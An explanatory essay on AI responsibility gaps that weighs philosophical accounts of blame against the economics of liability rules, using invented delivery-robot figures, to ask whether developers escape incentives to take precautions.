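# Whether responsibility gaps erode AI developers' incentives to take precautions

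## What is a responsibility gap, and why might it make AI developers careless?

A responsibility gap is a case in which a machine causes harm and no person meets the conditions for blame. Philosophers have argued about such gaps since 2004, mostly in relation to self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Much of the argument is about justice, because victims want someone to answer for the harm and no one can fairly be blamed. A more practical concern is that developers, the firms that build AI systems, may spend too little on preventing a certain kind of harm if they expect to escape blame for it. This claim draws on moral philosophy and the economics of accidents, and several steps in its reasoning could be wrong.

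### Matthias's argument

In an invented case, a company sells small delivery robots that drive along pavements. The software keeps learning after the sale by trying small variations in route and speed and keeping whatever shortens deliveries. The company tested the robots for months and found nothing wrong. A grocer buys one and follows the manual exactly. In its ninth week, the robot starts cutting across the exit of a car park, behind a hedge, because this saves forty seconds. In its twelfth week, it hits a child there. Who is to blame for the collision?

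In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody is responsible in cases like this. In his example, which is similar to the delivery robot, an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, learns that galloping saves battery power, starts galloping around the apartment, and injures a small child.

The argument starts from the conditions for blame. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control, meaning she could choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, these conditions usually settle who is responsible. The manual specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who follows it takes over control, and therefore responsibility, from the manufacturer. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias gives the example of a candle. Someone who burns down his house with a properly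 working candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

Learning removes the fixed specification on which this division rests. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct every line. In a neural network, the learned behaviour is stored in a large matrix of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so the developer can only feed in test cases and observe the outputs. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, as with the delivery robot) can reduce the developer's control further, because it continues where the machine works. By week twelve, the robot no longer behaves as it did in the company's tests. The designer also has to permit some errors for the system to improve at all. These happen on the street, where the robot's maker cannot watch it and the behaviour of strangers shapes what it learns.

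Society can then either do without such machines or accept harms for which nobody is to blame. Matthias thinks doing without them is unrealistic, because tasks such as traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complicated for simpler programs.

Two of his footnotes matter for incentives. One allows that a manufacturer might still answer for selling a machine without proper warning of its dangers. The other considers the reply that makers can predict their machines statistically, knowing, for example, that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance. He sets this reply aside because a statistic doesn't guarantee against error. That is arguable as a point about blame, but developers can take useful precautions without such a guarantee. A developer who cannot say which robot will learn a dangerous shortcut, or where, may still know that some of them will, and can pay for a check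 on every new route before the robots use it.

Responsibility gaps can also arise in systems that do not learn after sale. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019), a joint paper by engineers, a doctor, a lawyer and a philosopher, traces the gaps to unpredictable surroundings, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions that people used to make. For example, a robot whose software no longer changes can still encounter street conditions that its designers did not anticipate.

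### Three things called responsibility

The word "responsible" covers several things, and the incentive question gets muddled unless they stay apart.

*Culpability*, which is missing in a responsibility gap, means deserving blame for a harm. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm, and the law can impose it on someone who did nothing wrong. Matthias says in a note that he will not usually need to distinguish the two, and he concludes that the maker cannot be "morally responsible or liable". Burton and colleagues do distinguish them. They describe a responsibility gap, where nobody truly deserves moral blame, and a liability gap, where the injured bear their own losses because no manufacturer, operator or user has to pay. The causes overlap, but either gap can occur alone. If a statute made the robot company pay for every injury, the child's family would be compensated but still have nobody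 to resent. A reckless company, by contrast, might deserve blame but have no money to pay for the harm.

Developers also have a *forward-looking duty* to prevent harm, which exists before anything goes wrong. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, illustrate it with a scientist who handles a tube of poison. A fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die. She caused the deaths but isn't to blame for them, though she still had a duty beforehand to make sure that the room was sealed and the tubes had no cracks. Lauwaert and Oimann hold that a responsibility gap leaves such duties intact, and that developers of unpredictable systems must think about side effects even more carefully than other designers. That seems right, but the robot company can have a full duty to look for dangerous shortcuts and still have no selfish reason to do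 it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, treat this as a separate gap in "active responsibility", where the people who design and use AI may be unaware of their obligations, or may lack the ability or motivation to meet them.

Philosophers also discuss a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contributed to a harm that nobody can work out each person's share of the responsibility. Lauwaert and Oimann cite the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. One man had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Several people were to blame, and it was hard to find out who they were and how much blame each deserved, whereas in a true responsibility gap nobody would be to blame even if all the facts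 were known. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish the two less sharply and count the problem of many hands as one source of culpability gaps. The difference may matter little for incentives, since a firm that expects nobody to be able to establish its share of the blame has much the same reason to economise on precautions as one that expects to be blameless.

### The incentive claim

Matthias's 2004 paper is about the injustice of blaming people for what they could not control, and it contains little about how firms behave. In a later interview with The Irish Times (2023), he described the problem in terms of companies, saying that closing the gap means tackling the likes of Google and Apple.

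Santoni de Sio and Mecacci write that the more designers, regulators and operators can legitimately avoid blame, the weaker their incentive to prevent wrongdoing and to strive for safety, attention and skill. They give this claim two sentences, alongside worries about compensation and victims' feelings. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, rely on a similar mechanism in reverse. They want to hold users responsible for what their machines do, and expect this to push companies indirectly towards safer machines.

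Spelled out, the claim looks like this:

1. Some harms from learning systems are nobody's fault.
2. Where nobody is at fault, nobody bears a cost.
3. Developers take precautions only to avoid such costs.
4. So developers take too few precautions.

"Nobody" in the second line has to mean nobody who could have prevented the harm, because the injured child always bears a cost.

Each line could be false. If someone always had enough control, perhaps over the decision to release the robot at all, then no harm is faultless and the argument fails. Faultless harm can still cost a developer money if courts make firms pay without fault, or if customers stop buying. Developers may also have other reasons to take precautions, since engineers mostly do not want to hurt children and a regulator may insist on tests. The word "only" in the third line is surely too strong. If "partly" replaces it, the argument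 shows only that developers take fewer precautions than they would if they could be blamed, which may or may not be too few.

A developer who skips an obvious safety test is at fault, so there is no responsibility gap for the resulting harm. The claim that responsibility gaps make developers careless is therefore strongest for precautions that nobody would blame a developer for skipping, such as a long search for failures that no one has yet seen.

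### What "too few" means

A developer takes too few precautions if it skips some that would have cost less than the losses they prevented, including victims' losses. Some made-up figures show how this works.

Suppose each delivery robot has a 1% chance per year of seriously injuring someone, and an injury costs the victim $50,000. The expected loss is $500 per robot per year. A check on newly learned routes costs $200 per robot and cuts the chance to 0.4%, which lowers the expected loss to $200. The check is worth having because it prevents $300 in expected losses for $200. But if the company never has to compensate anyone, it spends $200 and gets no financial return.

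Economists call the victims' loss an *externality*, meaning a loss that falls on people other than the one whose decision caused it. *Deterrence* occurs when people change their conduct because they expect a bad consequence. Damages, fines and public blame can all deter a company if it expects them when it decides about the check. Compensation from another source, such as a public fund, helps the child's family but does not deter anyone.

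By this standard, some injuries are not worth preventing. Suppose the company could also slow the robots down, which would cost $150 per robot in lost deliveries and cut the chance of injury from 0.4% to 0.2%. That reduction in risk is worth only $100, so the company does not take too few precautions if it leaves the robots at their normal speed, even though more people will get hurt. Many readers will find that cold, but without some such standard it is hard to say what "too few" means. The conclusion can also fail even if all three premises hold, because if no precaution is worth its cost, a developer with no incentive to take precautions omits none that it should have taken.

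So far the figures concern the *care level*, which is how much the developer spends on precautions for each robot. The *activity level* is how many robots are out and for how many hours. Even with the route check, each robot causes $200 of expected injury a year. Suppose one more robot, on a quiet route, would earn the company $120 a year after all its own expenses, including the check. The company gains by sending it out, but everyone taken together is $80 a year worse off. If no further precaution is worth its cost, the remedy is to send out fewer robots. Since software costs little to copy, the choice of how widely to release a system may matter as much as the care that went into building it. Formal models of accident law show that a liability rule can correct the care level without changing the activity level.

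### Whether such gaps exist

Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility gaps exist. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a view like Matthias's to war. He argued that if an autonomous weapon commits what would ordinarily be a war crime, its programmers could neither predict nor control the act, and the commanding officer did not choose the target. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks there is an abundance of responsibility instead. On his account, anyone who contributes to a harm of a kind that she had an obligation to guard against must answer for it, even if she did nothing wrong, as a lorry driver who blamelessly runs over a child owes the parents an explanation. Engineers, testers, executives and users would therefore all have to answer for the delivery robot. But answering for a harm is different from deserving blame for it. Kiener accepts that critics will say blame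 is still missing, and replies that they must show why anyone would need it once a fair practice of answering is in place. Even with that reply, nobody is culpable, so the gap in culpability remains. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the disagreement to an older one about what makes a person responsible. Writers who believe in gaps think responsibility depends on facts about the person, chiefly her control and knowledge. Some who deny gaps agree, but think people have enough control; Johannes Himmelreich, for instance, argues that a commander who cannot control what a weapon does still controls the risk of harm. Others, such as Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh, think responsibility depends on our practices of holding people responsible, which can adapt to new machines. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who holds this last view and also believes in gaps,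 and they take no side.

Himmelreich's point about risk looks the most damaging to the idea of a gap, because the robot company certainly had some control over how often its robots would hurt people. But it doesn't rule out every gap, because a company can reduce a risk as far as anyone could reasonably ask and somebody may still get hurt. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse after their makers took every reasonable precaution, and that society accepts this. It is therefore reasonable to assume, for the sake of argument, that some harms from learning systems are nobody's fault, and that the child's injury is one of them.

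## Does the incentive to take care depend on someone being to blame?

Even if nobody deserves blame for the delivery robot's collision with the child, somebody who could have prevented it may still have to pay. The law often makes people pay for harm that was not their fault. When a shop's van driver carelessly runs someone over, the shop usually pays, even if it chose and trained the driver well. Someone who keeps a tiger generally pays for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was.

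The tiger is the closer parallel, because there may be nobody to blame when it escapes from a good cage, and the keeper pays anyway. In the shop's case, the driver is to blame even though the shop is not, so there is no gap in culpability. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) discusses a proposal by Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini to put learning robots under rules like the tiger keeper's, and compares the robots to livestock. Cows choose where to walk, but a farmer can owe damages when they wander into a neighbour's field.

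A keeper who expects to pay has a reason to buy a stronger cage even if no one blames her. The same is true of the robot company. The check on newly learned routes cost $200 per robot per year and prevented $300 of expected injury, so a company that must pay for every injury saves $100 per robot per year by buying it, whether or not it would be at fault. *Liability for Robots*, a paper on the economics of accident law, proposes a similar rule, under which manufacturers pay for accidents that involve no negligence and so have a reason to invest in safety research.

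### Liability gaps and retribution gaps

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher distinguishes a liability gap, where nobody has to compensate the victim, from a *retribution gap*, where people want a wrongdoer punished but nobody deserves punishment. A liability gap can arise because negligence usually requires that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury, and makers of learning robots often could not.

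Danaher thinks the liability gap is fairly easy to fill. Legislators could make manufacturers pay even when they are not at fault (strict liability), which would give the robot company a financial reason to buy the route check. Or they could set up a social insurance fund, which would compensate the child's family but wouldn't deter anyone.

The retribution gap is harder to fill, because no statute can make a blameless person deserve punishment. But people may punish her anyway. Danaher cites experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's norms even when doing so left them worse off, and he worries that the public will make scapegoats of programmers and manufacturers. The fear of becoming a scapegoat can deter an engineer from carelessness even where nobody deserves blame. In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020), Kraaijeveld replies to Danaher by trying to debunk the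 intuitions behind the desire for retribution. Even if he shows that this desire is unjustified, companies can fear it just as much.

Undeserved blame is a poor guide to precautions, though, because it can depend on things that have little to do with safety. Danaher describes a study by Kim and Hinds in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it was more autonomous and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. Another study found that people held robots more responsible the more human they looked. Danaher points out that a manufacturer could exploit this by building humanlike robots that explain little, so that people blame the machine rather than the company.

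### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Someone may still be culpable for the child's injury. No one at the company could have predicted that this robot would cut behind this hedge, but somebody decided how long to test the robots, whether to review the routes they learned, and when to start selling them. Philosophers call it *tracing* when they base blame for a harm on an earlier choice. For example, a driver who falls asleep has no control over the car, but we blame her because she chose to set off exhausted.

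Tracing works easily if the person made the earlier choice knowingly. Suppose a manager cancelled the review of new routes to save money, knowing that this put pedestrians at serious risk. She is to blame for what followed. Suppose instead that a review never occurred to her. On the standard view that Goetze describes, we can blame a person for a harm she did not foresee if she should have foreseen it, but philosophers disagree about what "should" requires. Michael Zimmerman holds that ignorance is culpable only if it results from an earlier act that the person knew to be wrong. The forgetful manager did no such thing, so he would excuse her. George Sher would blame her if her ignorance came from the beliefs, desires and dispositions that make her who she is, for example if she has never taken much interest in pedestrians. The size of the responsibility gap therefore depends partly on when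 people are to blame for ordinary forgetfulness, which is unsettled.

Whether a commander is reckless also depends on how precisely she must foresee the harm. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) addresses this question in discussing the legal scholar Neha Jain's work on autonomous weapons. A commander is reckless if she recognises a substantial risk and disregards it, but lawyers disagree about whether she must recognise the specific harm that occurred or only a general category that includes it. If a general category is enough, the robot company foresaw enough, because it knew that some of its robots would learn something dangerous.

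Everyone who sells a learning robot knows that it could hurt somebody, but foreseeing a risk makes someone reckless only if the risk was unreasonable to run. This knowledge therefore does not completely close the responsibility gap. Danaher also denies that building such a robot is always reckless, because we do not treat the makers of other useful devices that way and because it would be unfair to blame designers for behaviour they could not reasonably have expected.

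So tracing makes blame depend on whether the developer took reasonable precautions. Often the answer will be clear. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, points out that developers can, to a degree, find out how often a system errs, restrict its use accordingly, and keep training it until the risk is acceptable. For Gogoshin, the clear threat comes from people who release systems too early or accept their output without question in high-stakes decisions. Those people are at fault in the ordinary way.

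The remaining harm occurs despite reasonable testing, monitoring and release decisions. Nobody may know how much testing is reasonable for a new kind of machine, so it can be unclear which harms fall into this group. Each team member may also deserve only a small share of the blame because, as Danaher notes, large teams build sophisticated robots and no single person controls the result.

Deserved blame gives a developer no reason to take more care than people expect of her. If most companies test their robots for three months, three months will probably look reasonable, even if a fourth month would have revealed the shortcut and been well worth its cost.

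### When a payment becomes a price

Even if a company can bear costs without being blamed, blame may still matter for its precautions, because people may treat a payment without blame as the price of permission. Robert Cooter's "Prices and Sanctions" (1984) distinguishes a sanction, which is a penalty for doing what is forbidden, from a price, which is what someone pays to do what is permitted. A parking fine and a parking fee might be the same amount, but only the driver who gets the fine has done something wrong. If the robot company comes to see damages as a fee for running people over, it may stop considering whether doing so is wrong.

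The best-known evidence that this can happen is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind if parents came late, but the contract did not mention a penalty. For four weeks, the researchers counted late arrivals. Six of the centres, chosen at random, then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The other four introduced no fine. After twelve weeks, the six centres dropped the fine, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

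The fine made parents come late more often. In the six centres that introduced it, late arrivals averaged 8 a week per centre before the fine, about 16 while it was in force, and about 19 after it ended. In the other four centres, which had no fine, the average fell from 10 a week to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that they cannot distinguish between them with their data. The first is that the fine gave parents information about the consequences of being late. Before it, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and might have feared that the centre would expel their child. The fine suggested that they faced nothing worse than a small charge, and they still believed this after the fine was removed. The second is that the fine changed how parents saw being late. They had thought the teacher who waited was being generous and did not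 want to take advantage of her. Once the centre charged for the waiting, they treated it as a service and bought as much of it as they wanted.

The two explanations have different implications for AI developers. If the information explanation is right, a liability rule weakens precautions only when it reassures developers that they will face nothing worse than damages. Legislators could avoid that by keeping harsher penalties available, such as prosecution or a ban. If instead payment changes the meaning of the act, threatening harsher penalties would not restore developers' scruples.

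It is also unclear how general the effect is. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) adapted the study into surveys in which people recruited online responded to a described situation. Fines deterred these respondents, who returned to their earlier behaviour when the fines ended, and there was little sign that payment had displaced social motives. The researchers acknowledge that a survey is not a field experiment, and people imagining a fine may not behave like parents stuck at work. Still, the result is a reason not to rely too heavily on a study of ten day-care centres.

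The size of the payment also matters, and blame is most useful where damages fall short of the harm. The fine in Haifa was less than the cost of an hour's babysitting, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. A company that treats $50,000 per injury only as a price will still buy the route check. If courts awarded only $10,000, the check would save $60 in expected damages per robot but cost $200, so the company would buy it only out of conscience or fear of blame. If paying damages had also eased its conscience, the liability rule might leave pedestrians worse off than no rule at all.

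Cooter recommended prices when officials can measure harm more easily than they can identify the right conduct. This seems true of learning systems, since a court can value the harm from a broken leg more easily than it can say how many months of testing the robots needed.

### Firms and the people who work in them

The company pays the damages, but individual employees choose the precautions. For example, a product manager must decide this spring whether to pay for the route check. Her bonus depends on this year's deliveries, while the injuries and lawsuits may take two years to arrive, and by then she may work somewhere else. Strict liability gives her very little reason to want the check, even though it gives the shareholders one.

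A robot company can try to pass the incentive to take care on to its employees by tying their pay and promotion to safety, and it has more reason to do so if it expects to pay for injuries. To do this well, it has to know which employees' decisions made the robots more dangerous. When many people built a learning system, the company may be no better than a court at working this out, which leaves it with a small responsibility gap of its own.

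Danaher considers holding managers personally to blame under a rule borrowed from military law, where commanders can answer for their troops' crimes. The senior managers of a company that releases autonomous robots would have *command responsibility* for whatever the robots did. Knowing this in advance might make them more cautious about releasing dangerous robots and more willing to build in safeguards such as an off switch. But Danaher worries that the rule could be unjust. After the Second World War, an American tribunal condemned the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of what they were doing. Many people think this was unjust. Danaher also worries that a harsh rule might delay robots that would save lives, and that it would be difficult to apply to software written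 by a scattered network of volunteers.

Blaming individuals can even make products less safe. Gogoshin retells two cases from Bruce Waller, a philosopher who rejects moral responsibility altogether. In its early years, Toyota punished and fired assembly workers for mistakes, so they hid their mistakes where they could. Small problems grew into large ones, and the cars became notorious for their defects. Toyota later began to thank workers who reported problems and to look for causes in the production process, and the quality of its cars greatly improved. Errors in air traffic control reportedly fell dramatically after a similar change.

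These are before-and-after stories told by an opponent of blame, so they do not establish how much of the improvement came from removing blame. They are plausible, though, and they matter for AI because an engineer who notices a robot taking a strange route is often the only person who could warn anyone. Toyota itself still had a reputation to lose from bad cars, so the example supports removing blame from workers inside a firm that faces the consequences of its defects much more strongly than it supports shielding the firm from those consequences.

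### The excuse of unpredictability

Some people worry more about what excuses developers from blame than about how heavily blame falls. Suppose one robot company records why its robots choose each route and pays people to study the records. They notice robots cutting across car park exits. If a robot hits a child before the company acts, people will ask why it did nothing. A second company uses a model that nobody can inspect and keeps no records. When its robot hits a child, it says it could not have known. If unpredictability is a good excuse, the second company has spent less and is in the better moral position.

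Christian List and Philip Pettit make a similar argument about organisations in *Group Agency* (2011). A company's decisions can emerge from its procedures, such as votes in several committees, in a way that leaves no member fully to blame for the result. If we blamed only individuals, people would have an incentive to organise this way so that they could benefit from harm the group did without any of them being fully to blame. List and Pettit conclude that we should hold the group itself responsible. People could use a learning machine to avoid blame in the same way. Blaming the machine would achieve nothing, so the corresponding step is to hold the company responsible for what its machine does, whether or not anyone there could have predicted it.

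A defender of tracing can reply that the second company chose not to look, and that this choice may itself be blameworthy. This reply works well against managers who avoid finding things out because they suspect what they would find. Even by Zimmerman's strict test, they would be blameworthy if they knew that not looking was wrong. The reply works less well against a company that picks an inscrutable model because the model delivers parcels faster and crashes less often. That company's ignorance is a by-product of a decision most people would defend, and there may be no earlier fault to trace the blame to.

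The excuse that a harm was unforeseeable still makes inscrutable models somewhat more attractive to developers, though the argument doesn't show how much more. Developers have other reasons to understand their systems, including wanting them to work, and probably few engineers choose neural networks mainly to prepare a defence. Ignorance is also less of an advantage if each company has to pay for every injury, whether or not it could have foreseen it, although economists who model a firm's decision to investigate unknown risks find that this depends on the details.

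### Responsibility without blame

Goetze accepts that strict liability may be good policy but thinks it "solves the wrong problem". It settles who pays, but not whether that person did wrong, how her colleagues and the victim should treat her, or whether she deserves credit when the system does good. This objection does little to weaken the case for strict liability as a way to get the route check bought. It does show, however, that a cheque from the company gives the engineers themselves no reason to regard the injury as their concern.

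Goetze argues that developers can have duties to respond to harm their machines cause even if they are not to blame for it. Suppose a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner. The parents did not do it, but we expect them to apologise, help clean up and check that the cousin is unhurt. Goetze explains this by *moral entanglement*, which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins. Developers are entangled with their machines because they choose the training data, write the reward function and decide when training is complete. If a machine causes harm, they ought to help put things right, explain what happened, correct the system and review how they build such systems.

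Most of these duties begin after the harm, but an engineer who took them seriously would have a reason to prevent it. An engineer who didn't might face little professional pressure to take care. Goetze admits that professional bodies in computing rarely censure a member, and that a member who is expelled can go on working in the field, unlike a doctor found guilty of malpractice. Goetze suggests that these weak standards may be a sign that computing professionals have not accepted responsibility, perhaps partly because nobody has properly explained why it is theirs. A better explanation might persuade some of them, though Goetze offers no evidence that it would. On this account, the duty is also stronger the more central the connection is to a person's identity. An executive who joined last month may therefore feel it less than an engineer who has spent ten years on the robots, even if the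 executive controls the testing budget.

Gogoshin goes further and would do without blame. Blame can teach people to care about avoiding blame, as when a driver keeps to the speed limit to avoid a fine, without thinking about whom she might hit. Someone who acts from concern for others might take more care when nobody is watching, which is an advantage for precautions that outsiders cannot see. But fear of the fine does make the driver slow down, and a developer with little concern for others may not take precautions without something to fear.

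Gogoshin replaces blame with a version of Waller's *take-charge responsibility*, the kind that a captain has for a ship whether or not she would deserve blame for losing it. On this view, the people with a legitimate stake in an AI system should share control over it before its release. They would need to know what the system does and how often it fails, and they should consent only if its role is necessary enough and serves the public interest. Gogoshin leaves open exactly who these people are, but how much power they have matters at least as much. If they could keep the delivery robots off the pavement until the company had shown them its test results, the company would lose sales by not testing, even if nobody meant to punish it. If they could only advise, the product manager's bonus would still give her a reason to skip the tests.

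## How does liability without blame make a developer take care, and when does it fail?

Economists who model accident law mostly leave out blame. They assume that a firm chooses the level of care that minimizes the sum of its spending on precautions and its expected payments for accidents. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) surveys these models. In the simplest one, only the firm can affect the risk. If the firm spends x on care, the chance of an accident is p(x), and an accident causes a loss of L, then the expected cost to society is x + p(x)L. More care makes accidents less likely, but each additional dollar helps less. The model assumes that the firm knows the risk, so dangers that nobody knew about need separate treatment.

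### A worked example

The figures here are invented. The delivery-robot company trains a separate version of its software for each city. Its engineers know that a bad version could steer a whole fleet into traffic, which would cost drivers and pedestrians $50m. Before each release they can spend nothing, $1m, $2m or $3m on simulated tests. The table shows the results for one city, in millions of dollars.

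| Spent on tests | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Total cost | Company's cost with no liability | Company's cost under strict liability | Company's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 6% | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 1.25 | 4.25 | 3 | 4.25 | 3 |

The best choice is $2m. The first million prevents $2m of expected loss and the second prevents $1.5m, but the third prevents only $0.25m.

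If the company never pays for accidents, the tests are its only cost, and it runs none. Under strict liability it pays for any accident as well as the tests, so its own cost equals the total cost and it spends $2m. Under negligence it pays for an accident only if it took less than due care, the level of precaution the law requires. Suppose the court sets due care at $2m. If the company spends less, it also pays for accidents, and if it spends $3m it gains nothing, so it again spends $2m. Shavell credits the proof that both rules lead to the best level of care to a 1973 paper by J. P. Brown.

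Negligence is closer to blame than strict liability is, because the court asks whether the company did what it should have done. To decide this, the court needs to know how much the company tested and how much testing was worthwhile, as well as how large the harm was.

A court's mistake about due care can change how much the company spends. If the court thinks $1m of tests is enough, perhaps because other firms spend that much, the company spends $1m and the total cost rises to $4m. If the court demands $3m, the company complies and wastes most of the third million. Only a standard above $3.5m would make the company stop complying, spend $2m and pay for its accidents. Shavell adds that a firm tends to spend too much if it cannot predict the standard or fears that the court will underrate its precautions, because spending a little more on care can spare it a large judgment.

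Courts also cannot demand precautions that they cannot observe. For example, a court is unlikely to find out whether an engineer studied the test results or skimmed them. The negligence standard therefore leaves out such precautions, and blame does little to encourage them, since outsiders cannot see who skipped them. Under strict liability, however, the company still saves money by taking them.

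### Releasing too many systems

Under negligence, the company spends $2m on tests in each city and never pays for an accident. The tests leave a 3% chance of a $50m loss, which adds an expected $1.5m and brings the total cost to society to $3.5m per city. Suppose one more city would earn the company $3m before the cost of tests and accidents. The company would gain $1m by releasing its robots there, even though society as a whole would have an expected loss of $0.5m. Under strict liability, the company would bear the full $3.5m and stay out.

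*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) introduced this distinction between the care level and the activity level. In one of its examples, taxi drivers can avoid liability by driving carefully, so their fares do not cover the injuries that careful driving still causes. As a result, passengers take too many rides and taxis hit too many pedestrians. Under strict liability, drivers raise their fares to cover those injuries, and people take fewer taxis.

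In principle a court could find it negligent to enter one city too many, but it would have to weigh the value of deliveries in that city against the risk. Shavell suggests that courts mostly judge how carefully people act rather than how often because this comparison is difficult.

Strict liability has a corresponding weakness if victims can also affect the risk. A pedestrian who knows that the company will compensate her has less reason to look before crossing. Courts can refuse compensation to careless pedestrians, but a careful pedestrian still has no reason to walk less. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on the harm and on how much care each side took can lead both sides to choose the right activity level, because each would have to bear the whole loss to do so. The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity is more important to limit. Hardly anyone wants people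 to walk less to make room for delivery robots, so strict liability looks better in this case.

Liability without blame can still discourage useful releases. If the robots take vans off the road, other people benefit without paying the company, and a company that pays for every accident but cannot charge for every benefit may enter too few cities. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, prefer negligence where ordinary precautions already prevent most of the harm, because limiting the activity further would prevent little more harm and might sacrifice large benefits.

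### Who bears the residual loss

When the company has spent $2m on tests, $1.5m of expected loss remains in each city. Economists call this the *residual loss*, the harm that remains when everyone has taken due care. It is the economic counterpart of the responsibility gap, since people get hurt even though the company did everything it should have done. The two ideas are not quite the same, because careful taxi drivers also cause a residual loss, and explaining that doesn't require a theory of learning machines. Learning systems may increase the residual loss. Li and colleagues expect the systems' opacity to produce more accidents in which every party behaved properly.

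The law cannot eliminate the residual loss, so someone has to bear it. Victims bear it under negligence, and injurers bear it under strict liability. Only the party that bears it has a reason to do less of the risky activity.

With robots, there is also the question of which injurer should bear it, the grocer who operates the robot or the company that built it. *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes *manufacturer residual liability*, under which operators and victims answer for accidents caused by their own negligence, and the manufacturer pays for the rest. A grocer who ignored a warning light would pay for the resulting crash, and a pedestrian who ran out without looking would bear her own loss. If both had been careful, the company would pay, even if the robot had no defect and did not malfunction (Parisi, *Liability or no liability?*).

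This keeps the grocer careful, and the company again has a reason to pay for safety research. Guerra and colleagues expect safer robots to become cheaper and drive unsafe ones out of the market. They also expect the cost to reach operators and lead them to the right activity level, presumably because the manufacturer would include its expected damages in the price. That would work well if the company charged by the mile. A grocer who bought the robot outright has already paid the expected damages and has no reason to run it for fewer hours. Many AI developers charge by use, which would suit the proposal.

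*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models the division of liability between a developer and an expert who uses its AI system, such as a doctor who can ask for advice on choosing between a safe treatment and a risky one. If the system is reliable on that occasion, its advice is correct. Otherwise, the advice is no better than a coin toss. The developer can pay to make the system reliable more often, but the doctor cannot see how much it spent. She can pay to check the advice, though her checks sometimes miss an error.

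If the doctor is liable for harm to the patient, she has the right incentives to choose a treatment and to check the AI system's advice. But the developer invests nothing in reliability, because the doctor cannot see the investment and will not pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the doctor has less reason to check. She might even consult the system to shift liability if the treatment goes wrong. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the doctor liable is better only where getting her to check is critical. Once systems are accurate enough to need little checking, the developer should be liable. Before that point, a somewhat better system can do harm, because the doctor may stop checking while checks are still worthwhile.

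They also consider making the developer pay unless the doctor failed to supervise the system, which resembles the proposal by Guerra and colleagues. This rule further narrows the range of cases in which the doctor alone should be liable, but it requires a court to establish whether she supervised the system. The developer in the model has no interest in reliability unless it is liable, because the model assumes that nothing else motivates it to invest. The model therefore probably overstates the case for developer liability wherever users can find out which systems are reliable.

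Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without a formal model. They favour strict liability for developers because developers know things about their systems that outsiders cannot easily learn, and can usually reduce design risks most cheaply. They would hold most users liable only for fault. But they would limit a developer's strict liability to risks that were predictable when it built the system, which would exclude the unpredictable harms that worried Matthias.

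### When the developer may never have to pay

Now suppose the company expects to pay the $50m in only three out of ten cases where the law requires it, because victims often cannot prove what happened or decide not to sue. Its expected damages shrink to 30% of the loss. Its expected cost is then $1.5m if it does no tests and $1.9m if it spends $1m on them. Spending $2m or $3m costs more still, so it spends nothing. A negligence rule doesn't help, because $2m of due care also costs more than $1.5m of expected damages.

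Victims may have good reasons not to sue. A loss of $50m spread over 100,000 people is $500 each, too little to pay for a lawyer unless they can sue together. Even when a claim succeeds, the damages may be less than the harm. Shavell notes that courts tend to base damages for a death on the victim's future earnings. The award for a child is often low because those earnings are many years away. He suggests adding a fine payable to the state, which would increase deterrence without changing what the family receives.

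When some injurers escape liability, courts can make those they hold liable pay more. If the company pays in three cases out of ten, damages of about $167m in each of those three would bring its expected payment back to the full loss. Damages above the harm are usually called *punitive*, but here they make up for the cases in which the company doesn't pay, and they don't depend on anyone having behaved badly. Courts need some idea of how often injurers escape liability, and Shavell warns that if damages are too high, firms take excessive precautions and do too little of the activity that carries the risk.

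Liability can fail to make a developer take care when causation is hard to prove. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it was more likely than not to have caused the harm. Suppose ordinary traffic faults have a 12% chance of causing a pile-up in the city, and a company that runs no tests on its robots adds 10 percentage points. After a pile-up, the chance that the robots caused it is 10 in 22, or about 45%. Because this is below 50%, the company never pays damages, however careless it was.

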